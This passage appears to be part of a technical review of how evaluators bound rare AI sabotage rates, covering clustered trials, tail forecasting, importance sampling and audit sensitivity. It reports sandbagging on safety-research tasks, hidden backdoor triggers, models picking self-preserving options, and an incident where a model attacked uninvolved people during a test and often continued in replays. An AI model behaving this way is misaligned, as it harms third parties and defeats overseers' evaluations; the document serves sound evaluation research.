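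*CleanScore* (2026) applies the idea to a different kind of audit, which looks for an unfair advantage on the public version of a benchmark. It plants advantages of various sizes in the audit's own data and records how often the audit finds them. With 100 parent questions, each in several forms, the audit never detected an advantage of up to ten points and detected one of twenty points only 4% of the time. A clean result from an audit that small would have done almost nothing to rule out an unfair advantage, so the researchers registered a larger one.

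It is hard to produce sabotage at a known low rate. If a developer trains a model to sabotage about 1 run in 10,000, confirming that rate to within 20% takes about 250,000 runs. It would be easier to write a program that gives each task to a known saboteur with probability 1 in 10,000, and to an honest model otherwise. The evaluator then has to measure only how often the saboteur acts when it gets a task. The two models should write in a similar style, or the grader might learn to recognise the saboteur's style instead of the sabotage.

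Showing that an evaluation detects a given rate of sabotage at least 95% of the time also takes 59 repetitions, all of them successful. Reusing the same graded transcripts in different random mixtures makes this practical, at least for a grader whose verdict on one transcript doesn't depend on the others.

### Whether planted behaviour resembles the real thing

The main objection to all of these measurements is that planted misbehaviour may be easier or harder to find than misbehaviour that arises naturally. A positive control, like a blank, has to be "commutable", but nobody has a large collection of natural sabotage to compare the planted cases with.

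How developers plant a behaviour affects how often an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. For the same set of behaviours, at least one guess was right in an average of 51.3% of investigations with the methods that left the behaviours easiest to find, and 22.2% with the methods that left them hardest to find.

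Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues see reasons for error in both directions. Direct training might produce sandbaggers that are harder to detect than accidental ones, partly because they don't need to reason about what they are doing. But restoring the full performance of such models may be easier than restoring that of a model with its own goals. The direction of the error is therefore unknown, and no standard correction exists.

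Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each method on models produced in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them future models will resemble. An evaluator could then calculate the upper bound from the lowest sensitivity found. If a grader's sensitivity varied as much as the investigator's success did, the bound would be 2.3 times higher, which is a modest increase. The bound would be badly wrong only if real sabotage were far harder to recognise than any of the controls.

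Another reply is that natural cases do exist and can serve as a check. Shenoy and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than otherwise matched tasks that were not. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated that it meant to withhold help. OpenAI found this difference, which nobody had planted, by comparing average scores, as in the comparison derived above for sandbagging. Such a comparison can reveal a large gap between two kinds of task but can't identify the individual runs in which the model held back.

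Shenoy and colleagues describe their results as a calibration point rather than an estimate for sabotage in general. All their sabotage came from one person, who had to sabotage every project assigned for that purpose, whereas a real saboteur could wait for a favourable opportunity. To see how much this might matter, they looked at the cases that this person, before seeing any audits, had rated hardest to catch. There were only two, and no human or AI auditor even partially identified any of the planted flaws in either. Auditors were no less suspicious of these projects than of the others, so they might still have flagged them. But an evaluation that counts only confirmed sabotage would have had a measured sensitivity of zero for these cases, and a clean result would have given no upper bound on how often such cases occur.

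## When trials are not independent

An evaluator can produce 10,000 task runs by writing 100 scenarios and running each 100 times, but those runs may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. If nothing in a scenario leads the model to sabotage, the hundredth run will almost certainly show no sabotage, just like the first, so it adds very little information.

Trials can also share a template or the start of a conversation. For example, a benchmark may reword one request 25 times, or a tester may rewind a chat and try several continuations. Trials within such a group are more alike than trials from different groups. The 3/*n* bound assumes independence, so it is too low for these trials.

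### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people from a few villages. Their standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate from clustered trials, divided by the variance that the same number of independent trials would give. For clusters of equal size it is about

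design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials in a cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. ρ is 0 if trials in the same cluster are no more alike than trials from different clusters, and 1 if all trials in a cluster give the same result. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

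Kaur gives the example of a benchmark with 25 prompts in each family and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect here because each prompt shares it with 24 others.

Measured correlations are often higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. Because ρ was 0.258, these were equivalent to 407 independent answers. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with web search on questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, running each question 64 times. It found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. At those correlations, ten runs of one question would be equivalent to between 2.7 and 1.3 independent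 trials. These figures are for right and wrong answers, and the correlation for rare sabotage could be quite different.

As a cluster grows, its effective size approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also derives. If ρ is 0.2, a scenario is never worth more than five independent trials, however many times it is run.

All 10,000 runs also use the same model. This doesn't matter when estimating that model's own rate of sabotage. But if a developer uses the result as evidence about the next model trained in the same way, the runs form a single cluster. If the correlation within a model is 0.01, they provide no more information than 100 independent trials.

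Clustering isn't always a problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Voters rarely judged the same prompt twice, and allowing for clustering made almost no difference. When an evaluator compares two models on the same prompts, clustering even helps, because a difficult prompt is difficult for both.

### Bounds after a clean result

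*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adjusts the standard error of a score for questions that come in groups. The formula uses the difference between each question's score and the average. After a clean result, every question's score equals the average, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never misbehaves. For the same reason, a clean result gives no estimate of ρ.

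A tempting shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the rule of three. Kaur calls this a heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each family of prompts has its own rate and those rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The probability that a family of *m* prompts comes out clean is then

P(clean family) = product of (*b* + *j*) / (*a* + *b* + *j*), for *j* from 0 to *m* − 1

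with *a* = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ. To get the upper bound, the evaluator raises this to the power of the number of families, sets the result equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*. The table does this for 400 families of 25 prompts, with ρ = 0.1.

| Method | Upper bound after 10,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|
| Treat all prompts as independent | 0.030% |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.061% |
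| Rule of three with the effective sample size | 0.10% |
| Count each family as one trial | 0.75% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic here because the design effect describes variance, which depends heavily on the number of events in the worst families, while a clean result depends only on whether any events occur.

The evaluator must estimate ρ from other data, such as positive controls, an earlier model or a milder and more common kind of misbehaviour. Pooling different groups makes the estimate too high, because a difference between their averages looks like clustering. *Who Gets Named* warns of this, as does *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the beta-binomial model to repeated verdicts on the same item. An evaluator should therefore not estimate ρ from a mixture of positive controls and ordinary runs.

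Without a credible value for ρ, the evaluator can count each family as one trial. This is safe for any ρ, because a family is at least as likely to show the behaviour as any single prompt in it. If each of UK AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios ran twice, this method would give the earlier bound of 1.0%, compared with 0.5% for independent runs and about 0.67% for ρ = 0.5.

### Scenarios against runs

In a simpler model, a share *q* of scenarios can trigger the behaviour, and each run of such a scenario shows it with probability *r*. The overall rate is then *p* = *q* × *r*.

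A triggering scenario stays clean through *R* runs with probability (1 − *r*)^*R*, so it shows the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*. A scenario chosen at random both can trigger the behaviour and does so with probability *q*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*). For *S* scenarios chosen independently,

P(clean result) = [1 − *q*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*)]^*S*

Take *q* = 0.5% and *r* = 20%, which makes the overall rate 1 in 1,000, and a budget of 10,000 runs.

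| Scenarios | Runs of each | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 61% |
| 400 | 25 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0045% |

With 100 scenarios, there is a 61% chance that none of them can trigger the behaviour, and repeating them does not change that. The formula for independent trials would give a 0.0045% chance of observing no sabotage in every row. In this model ρ is almost equal to *r*, so the design effect for 100 runs per scenario is about 21, and the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 480 independent runs.

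Vets use the same calculation to plan disease surveys, with herds in place of scenarios and animals in place of runs. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that testing 9 animals in each of 62 herds is enough to find a virus present in 5% of herds and in 30% of the animals in an infected herd. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a European plan to test 30 deer from each of 100 areas and gives the detectable prevalence as 0.1%. That figure is correct if the 3,000 deer are independent. But if the disease were in 1% of areas and in 10% of the deer there, its prevalence would still be 0.1%, and the survey would miss it 38% of the time.

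### When repeated runs are worth buying

If creating a new scenario takes no time or money, running each scenario once is always the best way to find a rare behaviour or measure an average. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average as the between-task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the within-task variance divided by the total number of runs. If the total number of runs is fixed, only the first term depends on how the runs are divided among tasks. In their example, where tasks differ a lot, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

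But somebody has to write and check each new scenario. If that takes the same resources as *c* runs, the most efficient design uses the number of runs per scenario, *R*, that minimises (*c* + *R*) / (1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*).

| Cost of a new scenario | Best number of runs if *r* = 20% | Best number of runs if *r* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1 run | 3 | 14 |
| 10 runs | 7 | 42 |
| 100 runs | 15 | 114 |

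Repeating scenarios is more useful when *r* is low, because a scenario that can trigger sabotage will then usually get through its first few runs without any. Repetition is also the only option left once the evaluator has used every available scenario.

Repeated runs also show whether an event can be reproduced. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times on each of 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. A sensible plan for a sabotage evaluation is therefore to spread the first runs over as many scenarios as possible, then repeat the scenarios that produced a flag. The repeats help explain the flag but should be left out of the estimate of the overall rate, because the evaluator chose those scenarios for their results.

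### Two rates in the Claude 2 model card

Sampling several responses to each prompt creates two failure rates that are easy to confuse, one per prompt and one per response. The Claude 2 result mentioned earlier was 4 failures on 328 harmful prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the evaluation scored 1,640 responses, but 4 is the number of prompts that failed.

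The rate per prompt is 1.2%. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (one bad response to each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five responses to each prompt bad). The model card doesn't give the number of bad responses, but it does report that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. If responses were independent, so many failures on one prompt would be very unlikely at either rate.

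The choice of unit could also affect comparisons between models. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* described the model as twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. A ratio like this can change with the unit if one model fails occasionally on many prompts and the other fails consistently on a few.

Someone who asks once cares about the rate per response, while an attacker who can keep asking cares more about the share of prompts that ever work. Kaur recommends that developers report the number of prompts, the number of responses to each, the event count in the same unit, and ρ.

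### Variation across seeds and settings

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's response to a single prompt varies. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (The temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and the seed fixes the outcome of those choices.) An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had responses with different labels.

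Some of the variation came from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical responses differently. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 7B's responses received mixed labels on 81 prompts, and for at least 9 of those prompts all five responses were identical.

Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once. For the median combination in that group, an attacker would need about two attempts on average, which implies that the model complied about half the time. This closely resembles the two-level model, with *q* around 13% and *r* around one half, but sabotage may not follow the same pattern.

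Agents also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and some variation remained at temperature zero. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make software faster, the standard deviation of an agent's overall score between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points, while its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

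These studies reran the same tasks, so their figures leave out the error from the choice of tasks. If none of the 100 scenarios in a set can trigger sabotage, no rerun will show any, and the agreement between reruns is no evidence about other scenarios.

Changing the scenario can matter far more than changing the seed. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AISI study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated work environments. They looked for unsanctioned behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. The first versions of their tests typically produced none, so they modified the environments until some appeared. They also randomly varied 12 features, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for.

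One of the environments asks the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase. The Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless there was a conflict of goals. A test without that conflict would have come out clean however many times it ran. (The behaviour may have been harmless, since the models often just asked the user to clarify.)

Järviniemi and colleagues consider having only 11 truly different environments a major limit on their evidence. Even if a model never showed the behaviour in any of the 11, and these were a random sample, up to 24% of similar environments could still trigger it.

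### Triggers that the test never sampled

If an evaluator draws tasks at random from real use and runs each one once, the 3/*n* bound applies to the overall rate of sabotage, including sabotage set off by triggers that the test missed. The bound does not measure how much of real use the test left out.

Good and Turing developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen, while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. To apply it to an evaluation, we sort the tasks into types, count the types that appear exactly once, and divide by the number of tasks. To see why this works, suppose we remove one task at random and check whether any other task of its type remains. If 600 of 10,000 tasks are the only ones of their type, there will be no other task of that type 6% of the time.

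This doesn't mean that the sabotage rate could be 6%, because a model that sabotaged every unfamiliar type of task would almost certainly have done so during the test, when those 600 tasks were also new. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the tasks. If 297 handwritten scenarios each count as a separate type, the estimated chance that the next one will be a new type is 100%. Any wider conclusion then depends on the model behaving similarly in similar scenarios.

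The Good-Turing estimate adds up everything the test missed, so it can't distinguish thousands of very rare types from one fairly common type. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives a bound on the most common unseen type that holds however many types exist. For 10,000 tasks, this bound is about 0.10%, compared with 0.03% for a single type that the evaluator named before the test. It is higher because it covers every unseen type at once.

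A real task can have many features at the same time, such as a particular tool, a date or a conflict of goals. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, treat this case, assuming that features occur independently of one another. If there are *M* possible features, then with 95% confidence no unseen feature occurs in more than about

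ln(*M* / 0.05) / *n*

of tasks. With 1,000 possible features and 10,000 tasks, this is 0.099%.

Nobody has a complete list of the features that might trigger sabotage. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of features has no limit, no useful bound can depend on *n* and the confidence level alone. They derive a bound that also uses the average number of features seen per task. With ten features per task and 10,000 tasks, this bound is about 0.12%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes a little over 12,000 tasks in total.

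These bounds apply to how often a feature occurs in the tasks the evaluator sampled from. They do not protect against someone who knows the trigger, such as a secret phrase planted during training, and can put it into a task at will.

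## Estimating rates too low to sample directly

After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on the sabotage rate is about 3/*n* at best, so ruling out a rate of 1 in a billion by direct sampling would take at least about three billion trials. Evaluators can instead extrapolate from near misses, sample from a model that misbehaves more often and correct for the difference, split sabotage into stages that are each more common, or search for inputs that trigger it. Each method needs fewer trials but relies on an assumption that the evaluator often can't check.

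### Extrapolating from near misses

If a query triggers a behaviour once in 10,000 responses, a single response will almost certainly not show it. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer gives the probability of that answer. An evaluator can therefore measure a very low elicitation probability, the chance that a response to a given query shows the behaviour, without waiting for the behaviour to occur.

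Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p*(*x*) of every query *x* in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*(*x*)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to a rarer share of queries, and convert the score there back to a probability.

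The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for maxima, such as the worst flood in a century. For one broad family of distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. The method assumes the scores belong to this family. The theory allows two other families, for which the points would curve away from the line.

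Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If the scores lie on a straight line, the exponent moves a third of the remaining distance to zero each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Query | Power of ten | Elicitation probability |
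|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The same line also gives an overall rate, which is the average of all the elicitation probabilities. Here it is about 1.3 in a million, and a direct test would need about 2.3 million trials to detect it. However, 92% of that average comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, beyond the range of the measurements. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query would be 0.03% instead of 1.7%.

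### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological questions, they had a model write 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

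The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases. But the forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error from a factor of about 100 to a factor of about 20.

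In most of these tests the behaviour was one fixed sentence, whose probability is easy to calculate. Sabotage can take many forms, so an evaluator would have to sample many responses to each query and grade them. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries and at least 100 responses to each, counting the responses that contained a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, probably because the probabilities were much higher than in the other tests. An evaluator can't measure a probability far below 1% from 100 responses.

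Sampling also reintroduces false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of responses, then among 1,000 innocent queries with 100 responses each, about 14 will have three or more flags. These queries would fill all ten top places, so the evaluator would be extrapolating from the grader's mistakes.

A second set of experiments is closer to sabotage, because nobody asked the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that give a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant. They used these prompts when asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions. Each question had one misaligned option, which would increase the model's power, keep it from going offline, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere.

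The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the more important cases, where no system prompt in the test made that option the likelier one, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the bell-curve method's 18. The method had a much bigger advantage in forecasting how many system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned option, with an average error of a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

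### Later tests of the line

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same method on real prompts. They took 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They made forecasts for eleven open models, each from only 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, and at the worst size the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

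This is a harsh test, since 44 prompts is a very small sample and each figure describes the size at which the method did worst. With 5,000 prompts and other scores, such as the reply's length or toxicity, the forecasts were instead too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores have a ceiling, so that the true values level off while the line keeps rising.

Forecasts can be too low because the line describes only the kinds of query in the test. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000, yet it is almost certain to appear among 100,000 queries in real use. If that kind is much more dangerous than the rest, the true maximum will lie far above the line.

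Schwarzer and Niekum make forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune the model until forecasts from small samples match its behaviour on large ones. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But training a model against a score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. In their first runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved while the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks.

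### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also sample from a second model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are *k* responses from the second model, the estimate for the original model is

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × sum over *i* of *h*(*x*ᵢ) × P(*x*ᵢ under the original model) / P(*x*ᵢ under the second model)

Here *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the response contains the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio of probabilities is the response's weight.

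Suppose the original model gives harmful responses 1 time in 10,000, and the second model makes each harmful response exactly 5,000 times more likely, so it gives them half the time. Of 500 responses from the second model, about 250 are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate. Sampling the original model directly would take about 5 million responses to be as precise.

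In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because the second model doesn't raise the probability of every harmful response by the same amount. A few responses with large weights then make up most of the sum. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They made their second models by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Their vectors made the model less likely to refuse.

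One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one response per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Some of that increase may come from errors by the judge that labeled the responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, a model that never answered harmfully would still be flagged at least once on 63% of the requests.

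The lowest estimates are the least certain. The model Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to one request was about 5 in a trillion, too low to check by direct sampling. The comparison with direct sampling left out every request for which 10,000 direct responses contained nothing harmful. Even an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar requests. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in a million to 19%.

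Importance sampling fails when the original model misbehaves in ways the second model rarely does. Suppose half of the 1-in-10,000 probability belongs to a kind of harmful response the second model gives only once in a million. Five hundred samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If one such response does turn up, its weight of 50 will push the estimate up to about 10%. Averaged over many repeated runs, the estimates would equal the true value, but nearly all of them would be too low.

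Rare outputs can be unexpected. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a related sampling method to explore completions with extreme scores on a readability formula. The most extreme completions were highly repetitive and went well beyond anything in the training data, although the model gave them high probability. An evaluator who builds the second model around the kinds of sabotage people have imagined could easily leave out other kinds.

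The method also becomes harder to use as responses get longer, because the weight of a response is a product over its tokens. If the second model makes every token 1% less likely than the original does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 23,000. Angell and colleagues limit this by switching to the original model after the first few tokens, so later tokens don't change the weight. They give formulas for conversations with several turns but tested only single responses. Their steering also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often don't have.

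### Estimating without finding a bad input

Angell and colleagues fix the request and ask how often the response is harmful. The opposite problem is to let the input vary and ask how often it makes the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, began studying this because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until it has a chance to pursue other goals. Developers usually reduce rare failures through adversarial training, which means finding inputs that cause them and training the model on those. That doesn't work if nobody can find the inputs, so the Center looks for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes it.

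Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first such tests on language models. They asked how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one on inputs drawn from a known distribution. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random inputs, which was feasible only because the models were so small.

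"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular token when that is too rare to sample directly. Importance sampling, which did better overall, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Activation extrapolation works on the model's internal activations. One version splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million artificial activations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real ones did. This method assumes that the two parts are independent.

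In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found a weakness in that comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because its search found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but an evaluator wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. Activation extrapolation avoided the zeros but was usually too high, so its ranking depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. For rare sabotage, an estimate that is somewhat too high is much safer than an estimate of zero.

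The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a more ambitious aim of developing an algorithm that estimates a model's average behaviour from a full explanation of its internal structure. The explanation could be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm would use it. The goal in the general case is to match the accuracy of sampling. Parulekar and Liu note that Wu and others outperformed sampling in 2026, including on rare events, but for simple networks with random weights rather than trained language models.

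### Splitting a rare event into stages

A rare event often requires several less rare things to happen first. If every route to the event passes through the same stages, its probability is a product:

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(event | stage 2)

Suppose an event requires three stages, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, so the event has a probability of 1 in a million. If the evaluator starts 2,500 runs from the beginning of each stage, about 25 will succeed at each, and each stage's estimated probability will have a relative error of about 20%. The estimate for the whole event will then have a relative error of about 35% after 7,500 runs. Direct sampling would need more than 8 million runs to be as accurate.

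Runs for each later stage have to start from situations the model actually reaches, in the proportions in which it reaches them. If the evaluator writes the situations by hand, that stage's factor applies only to those situations. If just three of the first 2,500 runs reached stage 1, all the later runs descend from those three and form three clusters. If a model can sabotage a task without passing through the chosen stages, the product omits that route.

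Parulekar and Liu automate the choice of stages. Their method starts with a set of activations and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall too far. It repeats this until the activations produce the target token. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. It was usually closer to the truth than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. The method relies on a statistical description of typical activations, and when that description was inaccurate for extreme values, some estimates were far too low.

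Applying this to an AI agent would require a score for how close an unfinished task run is to sabotage. Nobody has a reliable one, so evaluators pick a stage themselves.

### The replays of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was running a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from a point just before the attack. They gave the model an edited summary of its work so far and let it continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access.

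| What the researchers added to the summary | Replays in which the model continued the attack |
|---|---|
| 16 edits suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real | All |
| The same edits and a section telling the model not to attack | 3 of 25 (12%) |

The second rate comes from only 25 replays, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.5% to 31%. Both rates, like the earlier figures for continuing another model's sabotage, apply only once the model is in the situation, and the replays don't measure how often that happens. With a 12% chance of attacking, the model would attack 1,200 times per million tasks if the situation arose in 1 task in 100, but only about once per million if it arose in 1 task in 100,000.

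All the replays also come from a single transcript, which the researchers chose because the model had attacked in it. They therefore form one cluster, and running a thousand more would teach us little about other situations. To cover more of them, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios with cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. The results give a broader picture of how models behave in such situations, but not of how often they arise in ordinary use.

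Asking a model about a situation can't replace replaying it, although asking takes far fewer resources. In one of the study's comparisons, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often reasoned that it might be under evaluation.

### What a failed search is worth

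Evaluators can also try to make a model misbehave, using human experts, automated attacks or extra training. As with the red-team campaigns discussed earlier, a failure is evidence of safety only if the search succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur writes the success rate against unsafe models as *q*₁ and the rate against safe ones as *q*₀. After *n* independent searches that all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

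Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Failed searches | Odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 729 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 (no change) |

With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, one failed search is better evidence than five failed searches with rates of 0.9 and 0.85.

A search can succeed against a safe model if it applies so much pressure or retraining that almost any model would misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for a behaviour can turn up instances too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common instances by searching the wrong kind of input.

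Both rates have to come from experiments on models that the evaluator knows to be safe or unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. Small experiments also give imprecise estimates. If 9 of 10 searches succeed against unsafe models and 1 of 10 against safe ones, the best estimate is the ninefold factor in the table. But with *q*₁ and *q*₀ each at its less favourable 95% limit, 0.61 and 0.39, the factor is only 1.5. With 100 searches of each kind and the same success rates, the less favourable limits give a factor of about 5.

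Tail forecasts can help evaluators decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheaper model for writing attacks or a better one. Choosing by forecast gave the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often right. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

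### A behaviour with one exact trigger

All four methods have trouble with a model that misbehaves only in response to one specific trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Suppose a trigger appears in 1 task in a million, and the model sabotages every task that contains it. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of missing the trigger. Suppose also that the elicitation probability in that test is 1 in a trillion for the top 1-in-100 task and 1 in 10 billion for the top 1-in-1,000 task. The line then predicts 1.6 in a million for the top 1-in-a-million task. The true value is 1, about 600,000 times higher.

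Drawing the line differently wouldn't help, because an otherwise identical model without the trigger would give the same 1,000 measurements and therefore the same forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast from common inputs can work if scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

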